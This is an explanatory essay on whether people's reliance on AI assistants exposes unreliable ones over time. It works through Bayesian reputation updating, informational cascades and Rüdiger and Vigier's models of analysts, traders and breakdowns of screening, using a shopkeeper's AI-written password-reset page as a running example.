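# Whether user reliance on AI advice screens out unreliable advisers over time

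## How following advice can serve as a test of the adviser

People often act on advice they can't fully check, whether it comes from a doctor, a stock analyst or an AI assistant. An adviser's ability is how often its information is right. Users rarely see ability directly, but many have some idea of it. If a user follows advisers she has reason to rate highly and ignores those she has reason to doubt, anyone who watches her choices learns part of what she knows. This is called screening, and in principle it could expose a bad adviser even if nobody ever checked its answers.

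Suppose a woman who runs a small online shop asks an AI assistant to write the page where customers reset their passwords. When she tries it, the email arrives and the new password opens the account. But she can't tell whether a stranger could use the page to get into someone else's account. She has no training in security and can't afford a consultant. She has to decide whether to put the page live with one small piece of evidence to go on. Last week she asked the same assistant about sales tax, which she knows well, and it got a threshold wrong.

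*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists insecure code among the dangers for people who rely on language models, along with unsafe health suggestions and a court brief in which lawyers cited six cases that didn't exist. Unlike the lawyers, who could have looked the cases up, the shopkeeper has no source to check.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a maze to illustrate why that difference matters so much. If an AI system only answers that a way through exists, a person must solve the maze herself or take the answer on faith. If it draws the path, she can trace it in seconds. A user who can check answers this way hardly needs to care about the AI's ability, because she can reject the bad ones individually. In another of the paper's examples, an AI system that is right one time in ten still raises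 a person's accuracy from 50% to 55%, so long as she can always tell when it is right. But most advice is harder to check than the maze. In 24 of the 29 task settings the paper tabulates, the AI's explanation gave people no real means of checking its answer. The shopkeeper's own test can prove that a page is bad, but a page that passes may still be unsafe.

### Who learns from her choice, and from what

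If she goes ahead, she learns nothing at first, because her choice came from what she already knew. She learns only if she gets ground-truth feedback, which means finding out afterwards what the correct answer was. Here, a break-in might show that the code was unsound. If there is no break-in, the code may be safe, or perhaps nobody has tried to break in. Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Valsecchi (2018) writes in *Learning from Experts*, a survey of the economics of advice, that the supplier of such a good knows more than the customer both before and after the service.

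Missing feedback also distorts the public record. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures, and found that cases of people relying on AI systems without adequate checks made up a sustained share of the entries over the past decade. Because the database contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported, it can't show how often people follow bad advice and never find out.

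A friend with a shop of her own hears that the page is live but doesn't know about the sales-tax mistake. That mistake is a private signal, meaning a user's own imperfect evidence about the adviser's ability, which others do not see. The friend sees only the choice and can try to infer the evidence behind it. Other people's reliance is second-hand evidence, and its usefulness depends on how closely their choices followed what they privately knew.

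The assistant's developer may never hear about the sales tax or the break-in, but it can see in bulk which answers people keep and which they discard. It can also test the assistant on questions with known answers, which the shopkeeper lacks. The developer is also the only one of the three who can change the assistant. Valsecchi's survey distinguishes people who act on an expert's advice from people who grade the expert. The shopkeeper is acting on the advice, the developer is grading the assistant, and the friend is trying to do both, since she wants to grade the assistant to decide what to do about her own shop.

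### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should one piece of evidence move anybody's opinion? Most models of this problem allow only two levels of ability, high and low. An adviser's reputation is then the probability that observers assign to its having high ability. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update, and it is easiest to use with odds. A reputation of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

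*odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (chance of the clue if ability is high ÷ chance of the clue if ability is low)*

Suppose the assistant starts with a reputation of 50%, and that a favourable clue, such as a correct answer on sales tax, turns up 70% of the time with a good adviser and 30% of the time with a bad one. A favourable clue would move the odds that the assistant is good from 1:1 to 7:3, which is a reputation of 70%. The actual clue was unfavourable, which happens 30% of the time with a good adviser and 70% of the time with a bad one, so the odds become 3:7 and the reputation drops from 50% to 30%. One clue of each kind would leave it at 50%.

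An established reputation changes less. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, and the same bad clue lowers them to 27 to 7, or about 79%.

How much a clue should change a user's mind about an adviser depends on the ratio. If the clue is just as common with bad advisers as with good ones, the ratio is 1 and the user shouldn't change their mind, however impressive the clue feels. Polished writing is a likely example. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models present made-up content in the same fluent and often confident prose as facts, so fluency is almost no evidence that an adviser is reliable.

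With decent clues, however, screening ought to be fast. A bad adviser in this example produces seven unfavourable clues for every three favourable ones. Starting from 50%, its reputation falls below 1% once the bad clues outnumber the good by six, which takes fifteen users on average. A popular AI assistant reaches that many very quickly. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent, which is doubtful when everyone is talking to the same system and may be misled by the same quirk. It also makes a bigger assumption, that everyone can see everyone else's clues, when others see at most what each user did.

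### Reliance, trust and overreliance

Reliance means acting on advice, while trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that set out this distinction for automated systems, defines trust as the expectation that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and an employee may have little trust in a tool but be required to use it.

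Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for watching what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. It also notes that most of this work measures reliance one interaction at a time, and that few researchers have followed how it develops. This leaves a gap in the evidence about what happens over months.

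Reliance also comes in degrees. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) asked 121 people which of three AI advisers they would consult, allow to draft a message, or allow to act on their behalf. Participants chose no adviser in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about acting. The tasks were hypothetical, so these figures measure stated willingness.

A person can also agree with advice without relying on it. If the shopkeeper had been about to write the same code herself, her using the assistant's version would not show how much weight she gives it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when it differs from her own. This definition works well for laboratory tasks, where the experimenter can collect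 the person's own answer beforehand. It fits the shopkeeper less well because she has no answer of her own to compare.

Overreliance means following advice more often than its accuracy warrants, but researchers have measured it in conflicting ways. They usually grade by outcome, counting an accepted wrong answer as overreliance and a rejected right answer as underreliance. Guo and colleagues describe how this leads to contradictory conclusions. Teams of a person and an AI system often do worse than the AI system alone, which suggests that people follow it too rarely. Yet when researchers count the errors, most of the losses come from people accepting wrong answers, which suggests that they follow it too often.

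Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by the strategy rather than the outcome. Judged by outcome, the shopkeeper's decision would be good or bad depending on whether a burglar turned up. If a person is right 60% of the time on a task and the AI system is right 99.999% of the time, following the system is sensible even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong. Calibrated reliance therefore means following the adviser when it can be expected to do better than the alternative, and not otherwise. Guo and colleagues refine this by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker. If that decision-maker would side with the AI system in six out of ten disagreements, a person who also sides with it in six isn't overrelying, but may have picked the wrong six.

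Calibrated reliance is good for the user, but whether it helps anyone else is a separate question. Suppose, for illustration, that a high-ability assistant writes a safe page 90% of the time and a low-ability one 60%. The shopkeeper could instead install an off-the-shelf plug-in that she thinks is 75% likely to be safe. After the sales-tax mistake, she thinks the assistant is only 30% likely to be high-ability, so its page has a 69% chance of being safe (0.3 × 90 plus 0.7 × 60), and she installs the plug-in. If the assistant had got the tax right, its reputation would be 70% and the chance of a safe page 81%, so she would have used its code. A friend who knows these probabilities can therefore infer from her choice whether the assistant got the tax right, which only she saw.

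If the plug-in were only 65% likely to be safe, both 81% and 69% would be higher, so the shopkeeper would use the assistant's code whatever happened with the sales tax. Her reliance would be perfectly calibrated, but her friend would learn nothing from it about the assistant.

In practice the friend probably won't know which plug-in was on offer. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she should expect the shopkeeper to use the code 85% of the time with a good assistant and 65% of the time with a bad one. Seeing the shopkeeper use the code then raises the assistant's reputation from 50% to only 57%, while a refusal still cuts it to 30%, because only a user with a bad clue would refuse. So one refusal can be much more informative than one acceptance.

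### What "screened out" could mean

Screening out an adviser can mean at least three things. First, the adviser's reputation can fall to nearly zero, though Bayes' rule with imperfect clues never takes it all the way. This is closest to the sense used in *Learning about analysts* (Rüdiger and Vigier, 2019), which treats a market as having learned an analyst's type once its beliefs come arbitrarily close to the truth. Second, people can stop using the adviser. *Pundits and Quacks* (Rüdiger and Vigier, 2014), an earlier working paper, describes the ordinary expectation that a pundit who kept giving bad advice would be "driven out of his trade". Third, if the adviser is software, the developer can correct or withdraw it.

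An assistant with a bad reputation may keep its users because their employer has built it into the software they work with, and a well-regarded assistant may lose users to a cheaper rival. Correction complicates the test further because it changes the system being tested. In the 2019 model, an analyst is permanently good or bad, so every clue about her stays relevant. A developer can replace the system behind an assistant while keeping the name, and the sales-tax mistake may then be evidence about a system that is no longer in use. Anyone who expects users to weed out bad AI advisers should specify whether they mean that those advisers will lose their reputation, lose their users, or be corrected.

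The formal question comes from finance, where an analyst's recommendation moves a stock's price and investors then use that price to judge the analyst. Rüdiger and Vigier's 2014 paper was motivated by the financial crisis, in which experts who had backed worthless assets kept excellent reputations until the collapse. Most earlier models let the market see the asset's true value afterwards, at least roughly. In their model the market never sees it, so it has to learn about the analyst from her recommendations and from the orders of traders, each of whom holds a private signal about her. The analyst can influence those orders, though not the company's worth. The traders want to make a profit and have no reason to make their orders informative for whoever trades next.

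## How users' choices reveal a bad adviser, and when they stop doing so

Screening can stall even when there is no stock market and the adviser isn't trying to hide anything. In an example with invented numbers, users consult the same AI assistant one after another, each with her own question. A high-ability assistant is right 90% of the time, a low-ability one 50%, and a user working alone 70%. Each user has a private signal about the assistant, which is favourable with probability 0.7 if its ability is high and 0.3 if it is low. She also sees whether each earlier user followed the assistant or worked alone, but nobody ever learns which answers were correct.

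A user should follow the assistant if she thinks its ability is more likely high than low. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she expects its answers to be right 70% of the time (halfway between 90% and 50%), the same as her own. Her private signal multiplies the odds of high ability by 7/3 or 3/7, as in the sales-tax example.

When the assistant's reputation is between 0.3 and 0.7, a favourable signal raises the user's belief that it is good above 50%, and an unfavourable one lowers it below 50%. Others can therefore tell from her choice which signal she had and update the reputation. Above 0.7, she follows the assistant even after an unfavourable signal, because she still thinks it is probably good. Below 0.3, she works alone even after a favourable one. In either case, others learn nothing about the assistant from her choice, which Rüdiger and Vigier call a breakdown of screening.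 The reputation stays the same, so every later user faces the same decision and makes the same choice.

Screening can end after very few users. Suppose an assistant's reputation starts at 0.55. If the first user follows the assistant, its reputation rises to 0.74 and screening ends. If she works alone, its reputation falls to 0.34, and the second user's choice either restores it to 0.55 or lowers it to 0.18, where nobody will use the assistant again. A low-ability assistant has a 0.3 probability of being permanently accepted after the first user's choice. With probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the first user works alone and the second follows the assistant, returning its reputation to 0.55. Its overall chance of permanent acceptance is therefore 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.21), or 0.38. By the same reasoning, users permanently abandon a high-ability assistant with probability 0.11.

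With a low-ability assistant, screening lasts about two choices on average. Users in the queue still hold the fifteen or so signals that would expose the assistant if everyone could see them, but those signals no longer affect anyone's choices.

Each of these users is choosing sensibly. At a reputation of 0.74, a user with an unfavourable signal thinks there is a 55% chance that the assistant is good, which makes its answer 72% likely to be right. Following it makes her two percentage points more likely to be right than acting on her doubts would. Acting on her doubts would let later users learn what she knew, but she would get no reward for that.

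The starting reputation also has a large effect. If it is 0.45 instead of 0.55, the two error rates swap, so users accept a bad assistant forever with probability 0.11 and drop a good one forever with probability 0.38. If a flattering launch review raised the reputation from 0.55 to just above 0.7, screening would end before the first user arrived.

### Informational herding

Economists first worked out this kind of stall for fashions, customs and new products. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, define an informational cascade as a situation in which a person's action doesn't depend on her private signal. In their simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worth having or not, and they toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. If the first two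 people adopt, the third does too, even if her own signal is against it. If signals are right 70% of the time, their formula gives a 25% chance that the crowd ends up making the wrong choice. Even when signals are barely better than chance, there is a more than 99.9% chance that a cascade has begun after ten people.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a starker case. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B, and general opinion favours A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them have private signals that B is better, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a signal for A. That cancels out her own signal for B, so she falls back on general opinion and also goes to A. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, because the second would have gone to A whatever her signal. The third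 is therefore in the same position as the second, as is everyone after her, and all hundred people eat at A.

Banerjee calls the harm that the second person does to everybody behind her a "herd externality". If she had gone to B, the third person would have learned of a signal in B's favour, and the rest would have followed her there. He concludes that people might agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices. In the queue of AI users, if the first fifteen chose without seeing one another's choices and everyone after them saw all fifteen, the chance that users accept a bad assistant forever would fall from 38% to about 6%, and the chance that they drop a good one forever would fall from 11% to about 3%. The fifteen would still have the starting reputation and their own signals to act on, but some would miss the chance to learn from those ahead of them.

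Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani and colleagues stress. Once a cascade has begun, further adoptions add no evidence, so a million followers provide no more information than the one or two people who started it. A public signal weaker than a single person's private signal can therefore break it. Suppose someone published the result of a test that high-ability assistants fail 40% of the time and low-ability ones 60%. This would be weaker evidence than each user's private signal, but if the assistant failed, its reputation would drop from 0.74 to about 0.66 and users' choices would become informative again. In the 1992 paper's calculations, with signals that are right 75% of the time, the chance of being in the right cascade by the thousandth person is 81% without public information, 86% with an average of one public release per thousand people, and 98% with ten.

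A user who knows more than the others can have a similar effect if she decides late enough. If her signal about the assistant is right 80% of the time rather than 70%, an unfavourable signal would lower her confidence in the assistant from 74% to 42%, and she would work alone. Others who knew how well informed she was would learn from her refusal. If she decided first, everyone else would follow her choice, and their actions would never reveal their own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that it may therefore be better for the best-informed people to decide last, although they see no obvious reason why that would happen by itself.

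The same paper shows that a noisy public announcement before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it makes the first person's choice less informative to the second. Once a cascade has begun, an announcement no longer carries this risk, because people's choices already provide no new information. Without outside evidence, though, a cascade can completely block learning, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021).

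Herding on an adviser can be harder to spot than the herds in these models, where everyone does the same thing. Rudiger and Vigier point out in their 2014 working paper that traders who defer to an expert don't copy one another's trades. One buys because the expert recommends buying, and the next may sell because the expert has changed his mind. Because their trades vary with the advice, they look as if they are judging it for themselves, but none of them is using what they privately know about the expert.

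### An analyst, a share and a queue of traders

Unlike the queue of AI users, the 2019 model has a market price and an adviser who may choose her advice strategically. A share is worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and nobody ever finds out which. In each period, an analyst gets new private information about the share and recommends buying or selling it. A good analyst's information is right more often than a bad analyst's, which may be worthless. Rüdiger and Vigier assume that a good analyst reports honestly, while a bad one recommends whatever is best for her reputation because her income depends on it.

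One new trader arrives in each period. He is either a speculator, who seeks profit and has a private signal about the analyst, or a random trader (the paper's term is liquidity trader), who buys, sells or stays out with probability one third each, for reasons unrelated to the share's value. He trades with market makers, who quote an ask price, at which they will sell, and a bid price, at which they will buy. Competition forces them to set the ask at the share's expected value given that someone wants to buy, and the bid at its expected value given that someone wants to sell.

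The model includes random traders because, without them, the dealers would know that every order came from somebody better informed and would quote prices that left that person no profit. Random traders also make the trading record less informative, because an onlooker can't tell whether a purchase came from a speculator who believes the analyst or from somebody who would have bought anyway.

In each period, the analyst receives her information and makes a recommendation. A trader then arrives, sees the recommendation and the prices, and decides what to do. The dealers and everyone else see the recommendation and the trader's order only afterwards, and then revise the analyst's reputation. The delay reflects how brokers often give recommendations to their clients before publishing them.

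The paper first analyses a simple version in which a bad analyst knows nothing about the share and thinks only about her reputation in the next period. A bad analyst in this version also never produces a favourable private signal, so a speculator who receives one knows that the analyst is good. He cannot be sure after an unfavourable signal, because good analysts sometimes produce those too.

### When a recommendation outweighs a doubt

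A speculator may hold two pieces of information that point in opposite directions. Suppose a good analyst is right 70% of the time, and an analyst of unknown quality has so far issued two more "buy" recommendations than "sell" recommendations. If she is good, the share is worth 0.84 on average, and one more "buy" would raise that to 0.93. If she is bad, her recommendations carry no information, and the share is worth 0.5 on average.

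Now a speculator with an unfavourable private signal hears her recommend buying. The dealers haven't heard this recommendation yet, which suggests that the price is too low. But her earlier recommendations have pushed the price up, so his own signal suggests that it is too high.

Her reputation decides which consideration wins. To put numbers on it, suppose that 30% of traders are speculators, that a good analyst produces a favourable signal 70% of the time, and that good and bad analysts are equally likely to recommend buying. Applying the paper's pricing rule, at a reputation of 60%:

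- The speculator's unfavourable signal lowers his own estimate that she is good to 31%.
- He therefore values the share at 0.63.
- The dealers will pay 0.66, so he sells, against her recommendation.

A speculator with a favourable signal would have bought. At a reputation of 97%, the same unfavourable signal lowers the speculator's estimate only to 91%. He values the share at 0.89 and the dealers charge 0.87, so he buys. A speculator with a favourable signal buys too, so a purchase no longer shows which signal the trader had.

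In this example, he switches at a reputation of about 95%. More generally, Rüdiger and Vigier define the threshold as the lowest reputation at which speculators follow both kinds of recommendation regardless of their private signals. Their Proposition 1 applies to the simple version of the model whenever one kind of recommendation leads the other by at least two. The analyst's reputation is then certain not to change in the next period if it is above the threshold, but may change if it is below. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of behaviour in which each person does the best they can given what the others do.

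The threshold depends on the analyst's record. If a good analyst is right only 55% of the time, other things equal, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 0.90 when "buy" recommendations outnumber "sell" recommendations by two, 0.93 when the lead is three and 0.95 when it is four. As the record becomes more one-sided, each new recommendation changes people's beliefs about the share less, and more of the price depends on whether the analyst deserved to be believed. A speculator who doubts her therefore has more to gain by acting on that doubt.

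When "buy" and "sell" recommendations are equal in number, a far lower reputation is enough to stop screening, about one third with the same mix of traders and signals. The price shows no trend for the trader to distrust, so his unfavourable signal makes the new recommendation less convincing but doesn't support the opposite one. An unknown analyst can therefore escape scrutiny with her first recommendation, even if people think she is more likely to be bad than good.

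### Why the bad analyst copies the good one

When traders' orders no longer reveal anything about the analyst, the public can still study the pattern of her recommendations. A good analyst's recommendations have a trend because they all concern the same share. If she is right 70% of the time and "buy" leads by two recommendations, the share is probably valuable, and her next recommendation will be "buy" with probability 64%. A bad analyst who knew nothing and reported honestly would recommend buying half the time, so the public could eventually identify her by the lack of a trend.

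So she recommends buying 64% of the time too. She can calculate this figure because it depends only on how accurate good analysts are and on the public record. No other frequency could last. If people expected bad analysts to recommend buying less often than good ones, each "buy" would improve her reputation, and she would want to recommend buying every time. If they expected bad analysts to recommend buying more often, she would always want to recommend selling.

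The bad analyst's recommendations and the traders' orders now both look exactly as they would if she were good, so nothing the public can see will change her reputation. This reputational cascade requires both that speculators ignore their private signals and that a bad analyst imitate a good one. A breakdown among the AI users in the queue requires only that users ignore their signals, because they see no pattern of advice that could expose a bad assistant.

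In the 2014 paper's model, a breakdown also increases the amount of worthless advice, at a time when traders have stopped checking who is giving it. Experts can choose to stay silent, and while screening works, a bad expert publishes fewer reports than a good one because every report gives traders a chance to judge him. During a breakdown he no longer faces that risk, so he publishes as often as a good expert would.

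### How much one trade reveals

The effect of a trade on the analyst's reputation follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose again that 30% of traders are speculators and that a good analyst produces a favourable signal 70% of the time. The other 70% of traders trade at random, and a third of them buy, so random buyers are 23.3% of all traders. After a "buy" recommendation from a good analyst, speculators with favourable signals also buy. They are 21% of all traders (0.3 × 0.7), which brings the total to 44.3%. If the analyst is bad, no speculator has a favourable signal, so only the random buyers buy. A purchase therefore multiplies the odds that she is good by 44.3 ÷ 23.3, or 1.9.

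The table gives the chance of each order after a "buy" recommendation, assuming that speculators with unfavourable signals sell while screening works.

| Trader's order | Chance if the analyst is good | Chance if she is bad | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| While screening works: buys | 44% | 23% | 1.9 |
| While screening works: stays out | 23% | 23% | 1 |
| While screening works: sells | 32% | 53% | 0.61 |
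| During a breakdown: buys | 53% | 53% | 1 |
| During a breakdown: stays out | 23% | 23% | 1 |
| During a breakdown: sells | 23% | 23% | 1 |

Traders are most likely to follow a recommendation when screening has broken down and the public can learn nothing about the analyst from their choices. While screening works, 44% of traders buy when a good analyst recommends it. In a breakdown, 53% buy whether she is good or bad. Somebody who judged analysts by how often people took their advice would therefore rate them most highly during a breakdown.

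Five confirming trades can raise an adviser's reputation from 0.25 to about 0.89. A reputation of 0.25 is odds of 1 to 3, and multiplying those odds by 1.9 for each trade gives about 8.3 to 1. In a simulation with these parameters, Rüdiger and Vigier report a reputation of 0.91 after five trades that agreed with the recommendations. The rough calculation differs slightly because it treats all five trades alike and leaves out what the recommendations themselves reveal. During a breakdown, each confirming trade multiplies the odds by 1, so even a hundred more would leave the reputation unchanged.

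### What happened in the simulations

That simulation follows one bad analyst for 30 periods, in a market where a good analyst would be right 55% of the time. Her reputation of 0.25 is low enough for screening to work at first, but the first five trades all happen to favor her. By then she has recommended buying four times and selling once, and the price has risen to 0.63, although she knows nothing about the share.

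Screening breaks down in period 7, and the bad analyst's reputation stops changing. She keeps recommending "buy", and by period 12 this one-sided record has pushed the threshold above her reputation, so speculators start acting on their private signals again. Because she is a bad analyst, her reputation should now fall, but another lucky trade raises it and causes a second breakdown, from period 13 to period 17. After that, a long series of trades goes against her recommendations. She recommends only "buy" from period 20 onwards, but hardly anyone believes her, and the price drifts back towards 0.5.

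This run illustrates the mechanism well, but it can't show how often screening breaks down. The paper also gives averages over 30,000 runs with different parameters (a starting reputation of 0.4 and a good analyst who is right 70% of the time). In those runs, screening broke down 34% of the time in the first five periods and 10% of the time over the first twenty.

The first period inflates these figures. Screening always breaks down then, because the starting reputation is 0.4 and there is no record to go on, and this accounts for 20 of the 34 percentage points. The rate is roughly 18% per period in periods 2 to 5 and only about 2% in periods 6 to 20. As a bad analyst's reputation falls, it becomes less likely to cross the threshold. The long breakdowns in the 30-period example come from a luckier run in a market with a less accurate good analyst, where the threshold is a little lower for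 the same record (about 0.90 instead of 0.95 when one kind of recommendation leads by two).

The paper also tries to separate the harm done by breakdowns from the harm done by the bad analyst's copying. In one comparison, the market receives information about the analyst in every period, as though screening never stopped. In another, a bad analyst honestly reports her worthless information and so recommends buying and selling at random. Removing breakdowns makes the bad analyst's reputation fall faster at first, but from period 13 onwards it is lower in the runs without copying, because by then it is easy to notice that her recommendations follow no trend. Removing copying also has a large effect on how far the price is from the share's true worth, whereas removing breakdowns has little. With these parameters, the bad analyst's strategic behaviour therefore does more harm than the breakdown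 of screening, even though her best chance to hide completely comes when screening has broken down.

Evidence from real markets is thinner. Rüdiger and Vigier cite Brown, Wei and Wermers, who found that mutual funds often herd in the direction of analysts' changed recommendations and that the stocks later tend to underperform. This could happen because traders defer to analysts, as in the model, or because funds overreact for reasons of their own. It doesn't show that any fund manager followed an analyst despite privately doubting her. Rüdiger and Vigier also cite Fang and Yasuda, who found that being elected to a well-known annual ranking predicts how well an analyst's later recommendations perform. An analyst's reputation therefore seems to carry at least some information about ability.

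### Why it matters when the dealers hear the advice

The breakdown depends on the dealers hearing the expert's recommendation after they set their prices. When Rudiger and Vigier (2014) instead let the dealers see it beforehand, the breakdown disappears.

In the earlier example, when the analyst's reputation was 97%, the speculator with an unfavourable signal valued the share at 0.89 after hearing "buy". He bought it because the dealers, who hadn't heard the recommendation, were charging 0.87. If they had heard it first, they would have offered to pay about 0.91, so he would have sold. A speculator with a favourable signal, who values the share at 0.93, would still have bought, at about 0.92. Once prices include the recommendation, a speculator's only advantage over the dealers is what he privately knows about the analyst, and he can profit from it only by acting on it.

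The 2014 paper proves that under this timing traders' orders always reflect their private signals, except when a good expert's reports so far balance exactly. The share then has the same expected value whether the expert is good or bad, so his ability has no bearing on the price and traders don't care which way they trade. Even so, a reputational cascade never begins. But when the dealers hear late, screening breaks down whenever the expert's reputation reaches the threshold. From any starting reputation above zero, an expert of either type has some chance of setting off a cascade, though the theorem doesn't establish how large that chance is.

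In the version with prompt dealers, screening survives because the market pays people to disagree with an overrated expert. If the public thinks too highly of him and he has been recommending "buy", the price is too high, and somebody who knows better can profit by selling. Users of an AI assistant have no such market. The shopkeeper who doubts the assistant can refuse its code but can't bet against it, so her doubts are visible only if they change what she does in her own shop. The queue of users without prices is therefore the closer comparison, and screening is harder to restart there. In the simple version of the 2019 model, a lengthening one-sided record eventually raises the threshold and restarts screening. In the queue, the threshold stays at 0.7 however many people follow the assistant, and users' choices become informative again only if evidence arrives from outside or somebody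 better informed joins.

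## Whether a low-ability adviser is found out in the long run

Rüdiger and Vigier show that a breakdown of screening eventually ends in the simple version of the share market, where the bad analyst knows nothing and the share's value never changes. She hides by matching the pattern of a good analyst's recommendations, which mostly point the same way. If a good analyst is right 70% of the time, the lead of one kind of recommendation over the other grows by about four with every ten recommendations. The longer the bad analyst hides, the larger this lead becomes in her own record, and this eventually ends the breakdown.

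Each addition to the lead raises the reputation the analyst needs to escape scrutiny. With 30% speculators and a good analyst who produces a favourable private signal 70% of the time, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 95% for a lead of two, 98% for three, 99.1% for four and 99.8% for six. An analyst with a reputation of 97% therefore escapes scrutiny at a lead of two, but faces it again after one more "buy". Proposition 2 shows that the threshold approaches 100% as the lead grows, so no reputation below 100% stays high enough.

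Suppose that the adviser's "buy" recommendations outnumber her "sell" recommendations by ten and her reputation is still 97%. If she is good, the share is almost certainly worth 1, and another "buy" would add only about 0.0001 to its expected value. If she is bad, her recommendations carry no information and the share is worth 0.5 on average. A trader's valuation therefore depends far more on her ability than on her latest recommendation. A speculator with an unfavourable signal about her thinks there is a 91% chance that she is good and values the share at 0.95. The dealers will pay nearly 0.98, so he sells, even if she has just recommended buying. A speculator with a favourable signal buys, even if she has just recommended selling. Their orders now reveal what they privately know about her.

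If the adviser has low ability, her reputation tends to fall from then on, and the share price falls with it. Rudiger and Vigier suggested in 2014 that some market crashes happen this way. Traders stop believing the advice that pushed the price up, even though there is no bad news about the company.

Proposition 3 makes the stronger claim that the market eventually learns the analyst's type. The 2014 paper's proof of a similar result starts from the fact that, under Bayes' rule, her reputation today is the best forecast of her reputation tomorrow for anyone who doesn't know her type. Because her reputation also stays between 0 and 1, it must eventually converge. The limit must be 0 or 1, because at any value in between, such as 0.6, her record would keep growing, traders would go back to acting on their signals, and their orders would keep moving her reputation by noticeable amounts.

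The market's belief also can't converge to the wrong answer. If an analyst is bad, the market's odds that she is good never rise on average above where they started, so large mistakes in her favour must be rare. A bad analyst who starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, has at most about a 3% chance of ever reaching 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. The analyst in the paper's 30-period simulation did this, so she was very lucky.

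Screening may take a long time to expose a bad analyst. While screening works, a typical bad analyst's reputation in this market takes about thirty trades to fall from 97% to 50%, and about forty more to fall to 1%. It falls this slowly because most of those trades come from people who know nothing about her.

### Hiding by being useful

Now suppose the bad analyst does know something and is right 60% of the time, against 70% for a good analyst. Rüdiger and Vigier's Theorem 1 covers this case as well as the earlier one. In any equilibrium, the market learns either the share's true value or the analyst's type.

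To avoid being found out, a low-ability adviser needs even the traders who doubt her to follow her recommendations. If her advice became worthless, they would start to trade against her long record, as they did before, and expose her, so her advice has to stay useful. But if she keeps giving useful advice indefinitely, traders eventually learn enough from it to work out what the share is worth.

Theorem 2 shows that a bad analyst can go undetected forever, with her reputation staying at its initial level, if she is right more than half the time and the traders' private signals about her are weak. Signals are weak when a bad analyst produces favourable ones almost as often as a good analyst does.

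If a low-ability analyst reported her information honestly, people would notice that she recommends buying less often than a good analyst does. When a long record already suggests that the share is valuable, a good analyst recommends buying 70% of the time, while the low-ability analyst's information favours buying only 60% of the time. She can't recommend buying at random 70% of the time either, because her advice would then be worthless. Instead, she reports all her "buy" signals truthfully and reports a quarter of her "sell" signals as "buy", which raises her rate to 70%. Her advice is now less informative than her signals, but it still has some value because she would recommend buying only 55% of the time if the share were worthless.

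The theorem guarantees only that some level of private signal accuracy is low enough, without specifying that level. In this example, with 30% speculators and a reputation of 50%, the paper's pricing rule implies that the signals can be at most about 57% accurate once the record is long. If they were right 70% of the time, as in the queue of AI users, a trader with an unfavourable signal would stop following her.

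Even when both conditions hold, a bad analyst may be found out, because there is always another equilibrium in which the market learns her type. In that equilibrium, traders expect a bad analyst's advice to become worthless, and she reveals herself by acting as though she knew nothing. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium a real market would reach. Theorem 1 also depends on good analysts being honest. If they could choose what to say, both types might talk nonsense, everyone might ignore them, and the market would learn neither the share's value nor the analyst's type.

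An adviser can also become useful by collecting information from the people she advises. *An informational Ponzi-scheme* (Silva, 2020) describes a fake expert who keeps her reputation permanently even though everyone can see whether her advice was right. In the paper's main example, each client has a clue that is useless without the previous client's clue, and only the expert has heard both. She combines them and is right 75% of the time. A genuine expert with special knowledge is also right 75% of the time, so no one can use the public record to tell the two apart.

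If a genuine expert could do better than 75%, this would work only if she sometimes gave bad advice on purpose. In Silva's model she has no reason not to, because every client consults her anyway, but real experts seem unlikely to do this. The fake's information is right as often as a genuine expert's, so she is not a low-ability adviser in the usual sense, and her clients are right to follow her advice even though they are mistaken about its source.

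### When the share's value keeps changing

So far the share's value has been fixed, which is why old recommendations could accumulate and count against the analyst. Rüdiger and Vigier's Proposition 5 covers a share whose value may change each period. Old recommendations then go out of date, so the latest one always gives traders information that the price doesn't contain. However small the chance of a new value, there is a level below 100% such that once the analyst's reputation exceeds it, her reputation never changes, even if she knows nothing.

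The extreme case is a share that gets a new value every period. The price then starts from 0.5 each time, so a sceptic has no history to bet against. With the same traders and signals as before, the threshold stays at one third. Suppose a bad analyst starts with a reputation of 25%. The first informative choice by a trader has a 30% chance of going in her favour, which would lift her reputation to 39%, above the threshold. After that, nobody will ever find out that she is bad, even if all her recommendations are random.

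An analyst can escape scrutiny here with a much lower reputation than in the market with a fixed value, so many bad analysts would escape it from the first day. In the fixed-value market, an analyst with a one-sided record needed a reputation of 95% or more, which a bad analyst rarely reaches.

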